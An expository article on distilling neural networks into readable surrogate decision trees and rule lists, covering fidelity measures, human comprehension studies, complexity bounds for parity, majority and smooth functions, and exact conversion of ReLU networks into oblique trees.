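# Size against fidelity in readable surrogates of image, pixel-based and language models

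## What a surrogate is and how its size and fidelity are measured

A neural network computes its output from thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. A long-standing alternative is to train a second, simpler model to copy the network, and to read that model instead. The simpler model is called the surrogate, and the network it copies is the teacher. Researchers have made surrogates of networks that diagnose heart disease, steer simulated robots and play video games. Most of these surrogates are decision trees or lists of rules. A surrogate has to behave like its teacher and be short enough to read, but these demands conflict because a closer copy usually needs more rules. The conflict is mild for a network that takes a dozen measurements of a patient and severe for one that takes pixels or text.

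### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input. The reader starts at the top node, called the root. Each node with branches below it holds a test, such as "is the heart rate above 120?", and the answer determines which branch to take. A node with no branches below it is a leaf, and it holds an output. The most common trees use axis-aligned tests, which compare one input variable with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, so it can express more in one node but is harder to check.

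A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the output. Any tree can be converted into rules by writing down the tests on the way to each leaf, so a tree with 12 leaves becomes 12 rules. These rules never overlap and can be read in any order, but in a true rule list the seventh rule applies only where the first six have failed, so the reader has to keep track of all six. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a quiz in which undergraduates used five kinds of rule model to make predictions by hand. They did worst with the ordered list, and the paper suggests that the "else-if" chain may be the reason.

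### Distilling a tree from a network

Engineers call the copying process distillation. They run the teacher on many inputs and train the tree on the resulting input-output pairs. They don't use the correct answers, so if the teacher labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", the tree should learn to output "dog" too. They hold out some inputs to measure how often the tree and teacher agree. Agreement on the training inputs would prove little, because a tree with one leaf per input could memorize them all.

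The usual fitting method is CART, short for "classification and regression trees", which dates from 1984. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, still fit their surrogates with the tree learner in scikit-learn, a free Python library whose trees follow CART. The algorithm puts all the inputs in one node, tries the available tests and keeps the one that best separates the teacher's outputs. A common score for this is the Gini impurity of a node,

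$$G = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the node's inputs to which the teacher gave output $k$. Suppose the teacher labels 50 of 100 inputs "brake" and 50 "go". The impurity is 0.5. A test sends 60 inputs to the left, 45 of them "brake", and 40 to the right, 5 of them "brake". The two new nodes have impurities of 0.375 and about 0.219, or 0.3125 when weighted by the number of inputs in each. If no other test gets lower, CART keeps this one and repeats the search inside each new node.

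CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best test available at each step and never revisits that choice. Suppose the teacher outputs "brake" when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. Neither switch lowers the impurity by itself, so CART's criterion gives no basis for choosing the two tests that together determine the output. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that greedy tree-building is a heuristic and that exact solvers can sometimes find the best tree, though the problems are hard in general and scale remains an obstacle. The size of a CART tree is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest tree with the same fidelity.

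Distillation into trees goes back to 1995, when Craven and Shavlik presented a program called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They addressed a weakness of ordinary tree-building, in which every test divides the data, so the tests near the bottom are based on only a handful of examples and are often poor. A surrogate can avoid this because the teacher can label any number of new inputs. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing a test. When the training data run short, it generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way down to the node and uses the network to label them.

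TREPAN also chooses which node to expand next. It takes the node with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ times the share of those on which the tree still disagrees with the network. A node that receives 5% of inputs and gets half of them wrong (0.025) comes before one that receives 20% and gets a tenth wrong (0.02). Growth stopped at 15 tests, a limit that Craven and Shavlik set to keep the trees comprehensible. They noted that in some domains a faithful description of the network might need a very large tree.

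| Task | Input variables | Tests in the tree | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

These averages from Craven and Shavlik's experiments are good results for trees that fit on a page. The networks were small, though, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and the inputs were already meaningful quantities. TREPAN's method of generating artificial inputs would also fail on images, because it draws each variable separately from its own distribution, and an image made by drawing every pixel separately is noise.

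### Fidelity, accuracy and reward

Write $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for held-out inputs from a stated distribution. Fidelity is the share of them on which the two give the same output:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) = T(x_i)].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. Accuracy has the same formula, with the correct answer $y_i$ in place of $T(x_i)$.

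Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse, but a surrogate can be as accurate as its teacher and still often disagree with it. Suppose each labels 90 of the same 100 photographs of cats and dogs correctly, but the teacher's ten mistakes are all on dark photographs and the surrogate's ten are all on blurred ones. They disagree on 20 photographs, so fidelity is 80%. In general, if the accuracies are $a$ and $b$, fidelity can lie anywhere from $a + b - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) up to $1 - |a - b|$. If both are 60% accurate, fidelity can be as low as 20%. On the DNA promoter task in the table, the tree and network were three points apart in accuracy and gave different answers on 14.3% of the test examples.

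A very small surrogate can also have high fidelity if the teacher's output rarely varies. If a teacher outputs "no" 95% of the time, a single leaf that always outputs "no" reaches 95% fidelity. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) set out to copy game-playing networks and found that one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded play, so one leaf copies it perfectly.

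Because fidelity is an average, rare behaviour barely affects it. Leaving out a rule that fires on one input in 200 lowers fidelity by at most half a percentage point, yet an auditor may be looking for that rule. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) warns that a regulator who limits the size of a tree to make it readable may cut out the branch that discriminates against a group of people.

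Surrogates of agents are measured by a third quantity besides size and fidelity, the reward. An agent follows a policy, a rule or network that maps what it observes to the action it takes, and receives reward from the environment as it acts. Ringer and Tokic compared the rewards of ten teachers with those of the trees distilled from them. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a small spacecraft, the teacher averaged 149 and the tree 233. They suspect that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. A gap of that size also means that the tree behaves differently from its teacher. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the tree's reward was 5,023 and the teacher's was 8,898.

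The distribution of inputs needs special care here because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. A tree fitted only to situations the teacher visits has no training data for any other situations its own mistakes lead to. The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the surrogate, records the action the teacher would take in each situation the surrogate reaches, adds these examples to the training data and fits the surrogate again. A fidelity figure for a policy therefore means little without a statement of whether it covers situations reached by the teacher or by the surrogate.

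### Measures of size

Researchers measure a surrogate's size by its number of nodes, leaves, rules or bytes, or by its depth (the number of tests on the longest path). When every test has two outcomes, a tree with $L$ leaves has $L - 1$ tests and $2L - 1$ nodes, and a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves. Printed with one node to a line and 50 lines to a page, a tree of 769 nodes takes about 15 pages and one of 9,757 nodes about 195.

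A tree's size also depends on what its nodes contain. TREPAN's tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", so its promoter trees averaged 9.2 tests but 23.8 separate conditions. A node count leaves out this complexity, and leaves out even more when the tests are oblique.

All these counts bear on whether a person can work through the model by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this simulatability and notes that, for a tree, it can mean either following the path for one input or taking in the whole model. The effort these require can differ greatly. Ringer and Tokic let their trees grow to 1,024 leaves. If such a tree is balanced, any single decision takes ten tests, which is a minute's work by hand, while the whole tree has 2,047 nodes and runs to 41 pages. Lipton concluded that trees and rule lists are not inherently readable, and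 that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The size limits that researchers propose depend heavily on whether they mean the size of the whole model or of the explanation for one output. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) limits the whole model to depth two and four leaves. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a limit of five to nine conditions for the explanation of one output. A balanced tree with nine conditions on every path would meet the second limit but have 512 leaves.

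### What readers manage

Experiments with people have tested only small models. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 respondents, most of them students and data-mining researchers, questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. When respondents had to classify an animal, which means following one path, 97.6% of answers were correct. When they had to find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that do not fly, they needed to scan the whole tree, and 72.8% of answers were correct (89% among the experts, 64% among the students). The tasks differ in more than the amount of reading, so size alone does not explain the drop. Still, people with some training made these errors on trees with at most 11 leaves.

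Within each task, extra leaves made people slower and the questions feel harder, but did not significantly affect correctness. Time depended most on how deep in the tree the needed leaf was. Across eleven trees, respondents' ratings of the difficulty of the tree as a whole had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. Piltaver and colleagues caution against extending these results to large trees.

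In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave participants sets of 2, 5 and 10 rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. Each additional line added about one second to response time. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds, and people were slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out in place. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had dropped participants who failed the practice questions and told the rest to put accuracy before speed, so people may have taken longer instead of making mistakes.

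A surrogate's format also affects how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) found that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees, rules or oblique rules. The format people find easiest to use is not always the one that helps them most. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) reports an experiment with a simulated car in which participants predicted the car's actions better from trees than from written explanations, but found the written ones easier to use.

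The size at which readers begin to fail is still unknown. Lage and colleagues take it as obvious that a tree of 5,000 nodes is harder to interpret than one of 5, but no experiment described here comes near 5,000 nodes. Ringer and Tokic (2026) still list user studies as future work.

### Seconds and bytes in place of readers

Since such studies are slow and expensive, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed two measurements that a computer can make. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the length of its program in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole program.

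Running time and size in bytes mean little when a software library does most of the computation, because large and small models can then look alike. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence, and run all the programs on the same processor. For MountainCar, a task with two observed numbers and three possible actions, a linear policy becomes three weighted sums and a few comparisons to find the largest. The two measurements can rank models differently, much as Lipton had argued. Trees run faster than small neural networks, but a network can take up fewer bytes than a tree.

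Both measurements are rough substitutes. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person working by hand finds multiplication harder. Short variable names reduce the byte count, but the respondents of Piltaver and colleagues clearly preferred trees with meaningful names. Neither measurement accounts for whether the reader knows what a variable stands for. Qian and colleagues distill their Atari agents into trees that test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. Such a tree can be short and quick to run, but a reader who follows every test still has to find out what the numbers mean.

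## Why the number of rules grows with the number of inputs

A surrogate tree can be long for two reasons. The teacher may compute something simple that takes many single-input tests to express, or it may contain so much arbitrary detail that it has no short description in any language. Better tests shorten the tree in the first case but not in the second.

### Simple functions that need long trees

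The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A person can work it out by counting the ones. The two-switch example on which CART's criterion failed was a parity of two bits, and the difficulty there was finding the tree. With more bits, even the smallest tree that computes parity is enormous.

Suppose all $2^n$ inputs are equally common, and take a leaf whose path leaves some bit untested. The inputs that reach it come in pairs that differ only in that bit. The two inputs in a pair have opposite parity, so the leaf gets exactly half of its inputs wrong, whatever it outputs. A leaf can do better only if its path tests all $n$ bits, and then it receives a single input. A tree with $s$ such leaves has a fidelity of at most

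$$F = \frac{s}{2^n} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{s}{2^n}\right),$$

so a fidelity of $1-\varepsilon$ requires $s \ge (1-2\varepsilon)\,2^n$ leaves. For 20 bits and 90% fidelity that is about 839,000 leaves, or some 33,500 pages at 50 nodes to a page. Every further bit doubles the number. Stopping a little early gains nothing: a tree that tests 19 of the 20 bits on every path has 524,288 leaves and agrees with parity half of the time, as a single leaf does.

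Overlapping rules need less space than a tree. A rule set, or formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), has no order and outputs "yes" if at least one of its rules applies. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, note that exact parity takes $2^{n-1}$ rules, the most that any function of $n$ bits can need, and prove that about $2^{(1-2\varepsilon)n}$ rules are enough for a fidelity of $1-\varepsilon$. For 20 bits, their construction reaches 87.5% fidelity with 32,768 rules of 15 conditions each, where a tree would need 786,432 leaves. Their lower bound shows that at least 1,536 rules are necessary at that fidelity. The number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of bits.

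Majority is a more natural function for a neural network. On 21 bits, it outputs "yes" when at least 11 of them are 1. A single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a network, computes this by adding up its inputs and comparing the sum with a threshold, as does one oblique test. An exact rule set, however, needs $\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$ rules, one for each input with exactly 11 ones. A rule that covers such an input has to require all 11 ones. If it omitted one, it would also cover the input in which that bit is 0, which has only 10 ones and should get a "no". A rule that requires 11 particular ones covers no other input with exactly 11 ones, so no two of these inputs can share a rule. The same argument applies to the "no" leaves of a tree, so the smallest exact tree has 705,432 leaves.

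A surrogate doesn't have to be exact, and majority is much easier to approximate than parity. A tree that tests one bit and outputs its value already agrees with the majority of 21 bits on 58.8% of inputs. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ rules are enough for any fixed error, and that this is the best possible up to a constant in the exponent. That constant depends on the error. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives a construction with about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ conditions in each rule and $0.69 \cdot 2^{\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon}$ rules, for an error of order $\varepsilon$. With 21 bits and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each rule would have 46 conditions, more than there are bits, so the bound is no help at that size. With 10,000 bits and the same $\varepsilon$, the construction reduces the number of rules from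 about $2^{9993}$ to about $2^{1000}$, which is still far too many to read.

A further layer of definitions reduces the size more. In *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, Amano (2009) proved that circuits with $d$ alternating layers of "and" and "or" need $2^{\Theta(n^{1/(2d-2)})}$ gates to approximate majority. A rule set has two layers, and adding a third lowers the exponent from the square root of $n$ to the fourth root. For 10,000 bits, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 100 to 10. In a readable model, the extra layer would consist of rules whose conditions are defined by other rules. Going by the response times that Lage and colleagues measured, each such definition would take a reader only a few seconds, which is worthwhile for a reduction this large.

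Inputs that vary continuously raise a similar problem. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the teacher outputs "yes" when $x_1 > x_2$. The oblique test $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ is exact. An axis-aligned tree has to imitate the diagonal with a staircase. Cut the $x_1$ axis into $m$ strips of width $1/m$, and in each strip place one threshold on $x_2$ at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree and the teacher then disagree on two right triangles per strip, each with two sides of length $1/(2m)$. Together the triangles have an area of $1/(4m^2)$, so over all the strips the error is

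$$m \times \frac{1}{4m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}.$$

Unequal strips give a larger error, because a strip of width $w$ adds $w^2/4$ to it. A fidelity of 99% takes 25 steps, with 25 tests on $x_2$ and 24 on $x_1$, and 99.9% takes 250 steps. More inputs make the staircase much larger. The boundary of $x_1 + \dots + x_{10} > 5$ is a nine-dimensional surface, and a grid with 25 divisions on each axis has roughly $25^9$ cells along it, or about four trillion. A single oblique test still reproduces the boundary exactly, which is why some researchers copy game-playing networks into oblique trees.

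Images add a difficulty because an object can appear in many places. Take an image of 27 by 27 pixels, each bright or dark, divided into a 9-by-9 grid of squares with nine pixels each. The teacher outputs "yes" if at least one of the 81 squares is completely bright. A rule set needs 81 rules with nine conditions each, while a tree needs more than $10^{77}$ leaves. There are $9^{81}$ images with exactly one dark pixel in every square, and all of them should get a "no". The tests leading to a correct "no" leaf must find a dark pixel in every square. If they missed a square, an image with that square completely bright could reach the same leaf. Since each of the $9^{81}$ images has only one dark pixel per square, no two of them can share a leaf.

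| Function | Rules in the smallest exact rule set | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | A shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 bits | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | Count the ones and check whether the count is odd |
| Majority of 21 bits | 352,716 | 705,432 | One oblique test |
| A bright square in one of 81 places | 81 | more than $10^{77}$ | One test of nine pixels, repeated 81 times |

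The result in the last row depends heavily on requiring exactness. If every pixel is bright or dark at random, 85% of images contain no bright square, so a single leaf that outputs "no" has 85% fidelity. Allowing the square to appear anywhere, not only on the grid, raises the number of possible positions to 625 and increases the number of rules accordingly. Each additional size or orientation multiplies the number of rules again. Trees and rule lists have no loops, so they must repeat the rules for each position. A program can use a loop instead, and a convolutional network, the standard type for images, applies the same weights at every position.

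### The least size for a given error

All these functions have short descriptions of some kind. To ask whether a teacher has any short description at all, one needs a measure of size that doesn't depend on the type of test. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity. For a function $g$, this is the number of bits in the smallest program that computes $g$, and its symbol is $K(g)$. For a teacher $f$ and a measure of error $E$, Rao defines the least error at a given size and the least size at a given error:

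$$e_f(k) = \inf_{K(g) \le k} E(f,g), \qquad \kappa_f(\delta) = \min\{k : \text{some } g \text{ with } K(g) \le k \text{ has } E(f,g) \le \delta\}.$$

The functions $e_f$ and $\kappa_f$ describe the same curve with the axes swapped, since $e_f(k) \le \delta$ exactly when $k \ge \kappa_f(\delta)$. The error $E$ can be an average over a distribution of inputs or the largest error on any input. If the outputs are labels and $E$ is the average rate of disagreement, then $E$ equals one minus fidelity.

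The definition of $K$ allows any program, including those nobody could read. Parity of a million bits, for example, has a very small $K$. A lower bound on $K$ therefore also applies to trees and rule lists, apart from the fixed length of a program that interprets them. An upper bound on $K$ does not guarantee that a readable surrogate exists. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so these definitions are useful for proofs but not for measuring a particular network.

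Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that if $g$ is less complex than $f$ by more than a constant, they differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, they would be the same function, and the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$. The theorem limits fidelity very little, because the two may differ on only one input. Suppose a network follows a simple rule on every black-and-white image of 784 pixels except one arbitrary image. Specifying that image takes about 784 bits. A surrogate that leaves it out is shorter by about that much and agrees with the network on all the other images, of which there are more than $10^{236}$, so its fidelity is practically perfect.

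### Smooth functions of many inputs

Stronger bounds need an assumption about the teacher. The usual one is that its output can't change abruptly. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$, so that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. Here $f$ is a real number, such as the score from which a classifier decides its label.

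Rao shows how to copy any such function with a grid. Let each of the $d$ inputs range from 0 to 1 and divide every axis into $m$ equal parts, which gives $m^d$ cells. In each cell, output the value of $f$ at the cell's centre. No point in a cell is further than $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ from the centre, so the error is at most $L\sqrt{d}/(2m)$. To keep it within $\delta$, choose

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\delta} \right\rceil.$$

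With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, two inputs need 8 divisions per axis and 64 cells. Ten inputs need 16 divisions per axis and about $10^{12}$ cells. The 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit need 140 divisions per axis and more than $10^{1682}$ cells. Each cell becomes a leaf of an axis-aligned tree. Rao gives the tree's size as on the order of $(L/\delta)^d \log(L/\delta)$. This omits a factor of $(\sqrt{d}/2)^d$ as if it were constant, but the factor grows with $d$ and exceeds $10^{898}$ for 784 pixels.

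The grid is only an upper bound, since it is enough for every smooth function and a particular function may need far less. Rao also gives a lower bound, showing that the worst-case error of any $k$-bit program is at least proportional to $L/2^{k/d}$. This bound does not support Rao's conclusion that exponential growth is unavoidable, because setting the error to $\delta$ and solving for $k$ gives about $d \log_2(L/\delta)$ bits, which grows only in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. For 784 pixels and $L/\delta = 10$, ignoring constants, this is about 2,600 bits, or 325 bytes.

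The bound is also false as stated. Rao asserts it for every Lipschitz function, but the function that always outputs 0 is $L$-Lipschitz for every positive $L$, and a tiny program reproduces it without error. The Lipschitz condition limits how much $f$ can vary within a region, but Rao wrongly assumes in the proof that $f$ varies that much.

The conclusion does hold for the worst smooth function, and the proof is much older. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, calculated how many functions in a smooth class can be distinguished at a given error. The logarithm of that number, called the metric entropy of the class, is the number of bits needed to single out one of those functions. Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, gives a version with explicit constants that is easy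 to follow for $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

Halving the cube of inputs along each axis gives $2^d$ cells. In the middle of each cell, a function can either have a bump of height 0.25 that falls to zero at the cell's edges or stay flat. The slopes never exceed 1, so all these functions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Each choice of bumps gives a different function, for $2^{2^d}$ in total. Any two differ by 0.25 in the middle of some cell, so no surrogate can be within 0.1 of both, and each function needs its own surrogate. But only $2^{2^d} - 1$ strings have fewer than $2^d$ bits, so at least one function has no adequate description shorter than $2^d$ bits.

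| Inputs | Cells in the grid, enough for every such function | Bits that the worst such function needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | at least 4 |
| 10 | about $10^{12}$ | at least 1,024 |
| 784 | more than $10^{1682}$ | at least $10^{236}$ |

Both columns grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but they are far apart because neither construction is efficient. The argument only counts strings of bits, so it applies to trees, formulas, computer programs and English prose.

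The choice of language can still greatly affect how many bits a particular function needs. Vozmishchev encoded one formula for a function of a single variable in 1,878 bits with a loop and in 70,343 bits without one. Counting parameters instead of bits can also mislead. Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, notes that with certain unusual activation functions, a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. The complexity is then in the digits of the weights. An oblique tree can hide complexity in the same way if it has few nodes but its weights need many decimal places.

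### Worst-case error and average error

These bounds limit the largest error on any input, whereas fidelity is an average. Averaging alone does not remove the exponential growth. Clements (1963), in *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions*, proved that the metric entropy has the same order, $(1/\delta)^{d/q}$, when the error is averaged over the cube. Here $q$ measures smoothness and equals 1 for Lipschitz functions and 2 if their slopes are also Lipschitz. Doubling $q$ halves the exponent, so 784 pixels with $q = 2$ give the same order as 392 pixels with $q = 1$.

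That result describes what happens as the error shrinks while the number of inputs stays fixed. A surrogate of an image classifier instead has a moderate error and a great many inputs, and there the average case is much milder. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (Bizeul and Klartag, 2025) covers inputs that follow a bell curve in each of $d$ dimensions, and some more general distributions. Under the bell curve, a 1-Lipschitz function has a variance of at most 1, however many inputs it has. A polynomial of degree $m$ can approximate it with a mean squared error of at most $1/(m+1)$, and has $\binom{d+m}{m}$ coefficients.

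For 784 inputs, a linear function with 785 coefficients reduces the mean squared error to at most 1/2, and a quadratic with 308,505 coefficients reduces it to at most 1/3. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes a polynomial of degree 9, with about $3 \times 10^{20}$ coefficients. At a fixed error, the number of coefficients grows as a power of the number of inputs. Bizeul and Klartag also prove a lower bound of the same general form on the metric entropy. "Exponential in the number of pixels" is therefore too strong a claim about the average error of a smooth score, although the polynomials also soon become unreadable.

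A small error in a score can also change the label. If a classifier outputs "dog" whenever the score is above 0.5, a surrogate whose score is always within 0.1 of the teacher's is guaranteed to give the same label only where the teacher's score is below 0.4 or above 0.6. If most inputs have scores near the threshold, a surrogate that closely matches the scores can still have low fidelity. The tree bound for parity shows that matching labels even on average can require a very large tree when the tests are unsuitable.

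### Functions with no pattern

A teacher that assigns its labels by coin flips is the hardest to approximate. According to Rao's theorem, a random function that labels each of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs 0 or 1 almost certainly disagrees with every program of up to about $2^n - n$ bits on at least a quarter of the inputs.

A simple program is a counterexample to the stated range. It stores the correct labels for slightly more than half of the inputs and outputs 0 on all others, where it is right about half of the time. It reaches 75% fidelity with little more than $2^n/2$ bits. The error is near the end of the proof, where Rao multiplies the number of programs, about $2^{k+1}$, by a bound of $e^{-2^n/8}$ on the chance that any given program reaches 75%. Rao treats the product as negligible, but this holds only while $k$ is below about $0.18 \cdot 2^n$.

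The correct threshold comes from counting. A single surrogate is within error $\varepsilon$ of roughly $2^{H(\varepsilon)\,2^n}$ functions, where

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

There are $2^{2^n}$ functions, so covering them all takes about $2^{(1-H(\varepsilon))\,2^n}$ surrogates, and specifying one surrogate takes about $(1-H(\varepsilon))\,2^n$ bits. For 75% fidelity, this is $0.19 \cdot 2^n$ bits, about a fifth of Rao's figure. With 20 input bits, that is about 198,000 bits for 75% fidelity and 557,000 for 90%.

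Blais and Tan use the same quantity to bound the number of rules. Since there are $3^n$ possible rules (each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter), the average random function needs at least

$$\frac{(1-H(\varepsilon))\,2^n}{\log_2(e \cdot 3^n)}$$

of them, or about 16,800 for 20 bits at 90% fidelity. No improvement in the tests would help here, because the labels have no pattern for the tests to express.

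### Trained networks and natural images

A trained network is far simpler than a random function or the worst smooth one. Rao proves that $\kappa_f(\delta)$ cannot exceed $K(f)$, because the teacher's own program is always an exact description of it. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, plus a short program to run it, while the worst smooth function of 784 inputs takes at least $10^{236}$ bits. Any network that fits on a disk is therefore extremely simple by the standard of these bounds, and they cannot imply that its surrogate must be larger than the network. Rao also bases a claim about regulation on these theorems, and that claim has the same limitation.

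If a tree that copies a network is larger than the network, its size can't be due to the lack of a short description, because the network is itself a shorter one. Parity and majority suggest a more likely cause, which is that a small network can compute some functions that take a very large tree to express when each test uses a single input. The bounds don't settle whether networks trained on real tasks compute such functions, which is an empirical question.

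They also treat every combination of pixel values as a possible input, while natural images make up a tiny part of that space. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many independent directions of variation a collection of images has. Their method looks at the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours. On a line, doubling the radius of a search doubles the number of neighbours in it, on a surface it multiplies the number by four, and in $m$ dimensions by $2^m$. Write $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$ for the distances from one image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate of the dimension around that image is

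$$\hat{m} = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

Pope and colleagues combined these local estimates over each dataset, with $k$ from 3 to 20. They estimated a dimension of 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels each), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet (photographs with 150,528 values each).

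The ranges show how much the estimate depends on $k$. The method also assumes that images lie evenly spread on a smooth surface, at least locally, and nobody knows whether they do. To check the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator with 128 input numbers, held all but ten at zero and estimated the dimension of the images it produced. The estimate settled near ten, as expected. They also trained classifiers on generated images and found that images with a higher intrinsic dimension required more training examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images without changing their intrinsic dimension made little difference.

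A surrogate can be smaller for the same reason. A lemma in *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) bounds the metric entropy of Lipschitz functions on a set by the number of small balls needed to cover that set, regardless of how many coordinates the surrounding space has. If the images filled a cube of 7 to 13 dimensions, the grid for $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$ would have between $10^8$ and $4 \times 10^{16}$ cells instead of $10^{1682}$. For ImageNet's 26 to 43 dimensions, it would have between $6 \times 10^{36}$ and $2 \times 10^{65}$. These counts are illustrative, because real images don't fill a cube and a network may be much steeper than $L = 1$, but they are still far more cells than anyone could read. A surrogate made smaller in this way also has no guarantee of fidelity on inputs unlike those in the collection, such as images altered by an attacker.

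Even when a few numbers describe every image, a tree that tests individual pixels can't use those numbers directly. Suppose each image is 28 by 28 pixels and dark except for one bright dot, and the teacher outputs "yes" if the dot is in the left half. The dot's row and column fully describe each image, and a tree that takes the column number as an input needs only one test. If the inputs are pixels, each test only checks whether the dot is at one particular place, so an exact tree needs 392 tests, and a tree with 99% fidelity still needs 385.

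## From an exact copy to a small tree

A tree that allows oblique tests can reproduce many neural networks exactly on every possible input, but such a copy is usually far too large to read. Every way of shrinking it lowers fidelity, complicates the tests, takes more computing time or gives up the original teacher.

### Turning a network into a tree

The exact conversion applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two units,

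$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which outputs "yes" when $h_1 + h_2 > 0.5$. Each unit is either on or off. That gives four cases, and in each of them the network reduces to one linear formula.

| Is $x_1 > x_2$? | Is $x_1 + x_2 > 1$? | $h_1 + h_2$ | The network outputs "yes" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | $0$ | never |
| yes | no | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$ |
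| no | yes | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$ |
| yes | yes | $2x_1 - 1$ | $x_1 > 0.75$ |

The table is already a tree. The root tests whether $x_1 > x_2$, the next level tests whether $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and the last level applies the test in the final column. The tree has six tests and seven leaves and agrees with the network on every input. For the input (0.8, 0.4), the units output 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the network outputs "yes". The tree reaches the same answer because 0.8 is greater than 0.75.

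Further layers work the same way. Once the tests along a path have fixed which first-layer units are on, the input to each second-layer unit is a linear formula in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so another oblique test determines whether that unit is on. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers by Nguyen and colleagues (2020) and Aytekin (2022), and extends the proofs to convolutional and recurrent networks with bias terms.

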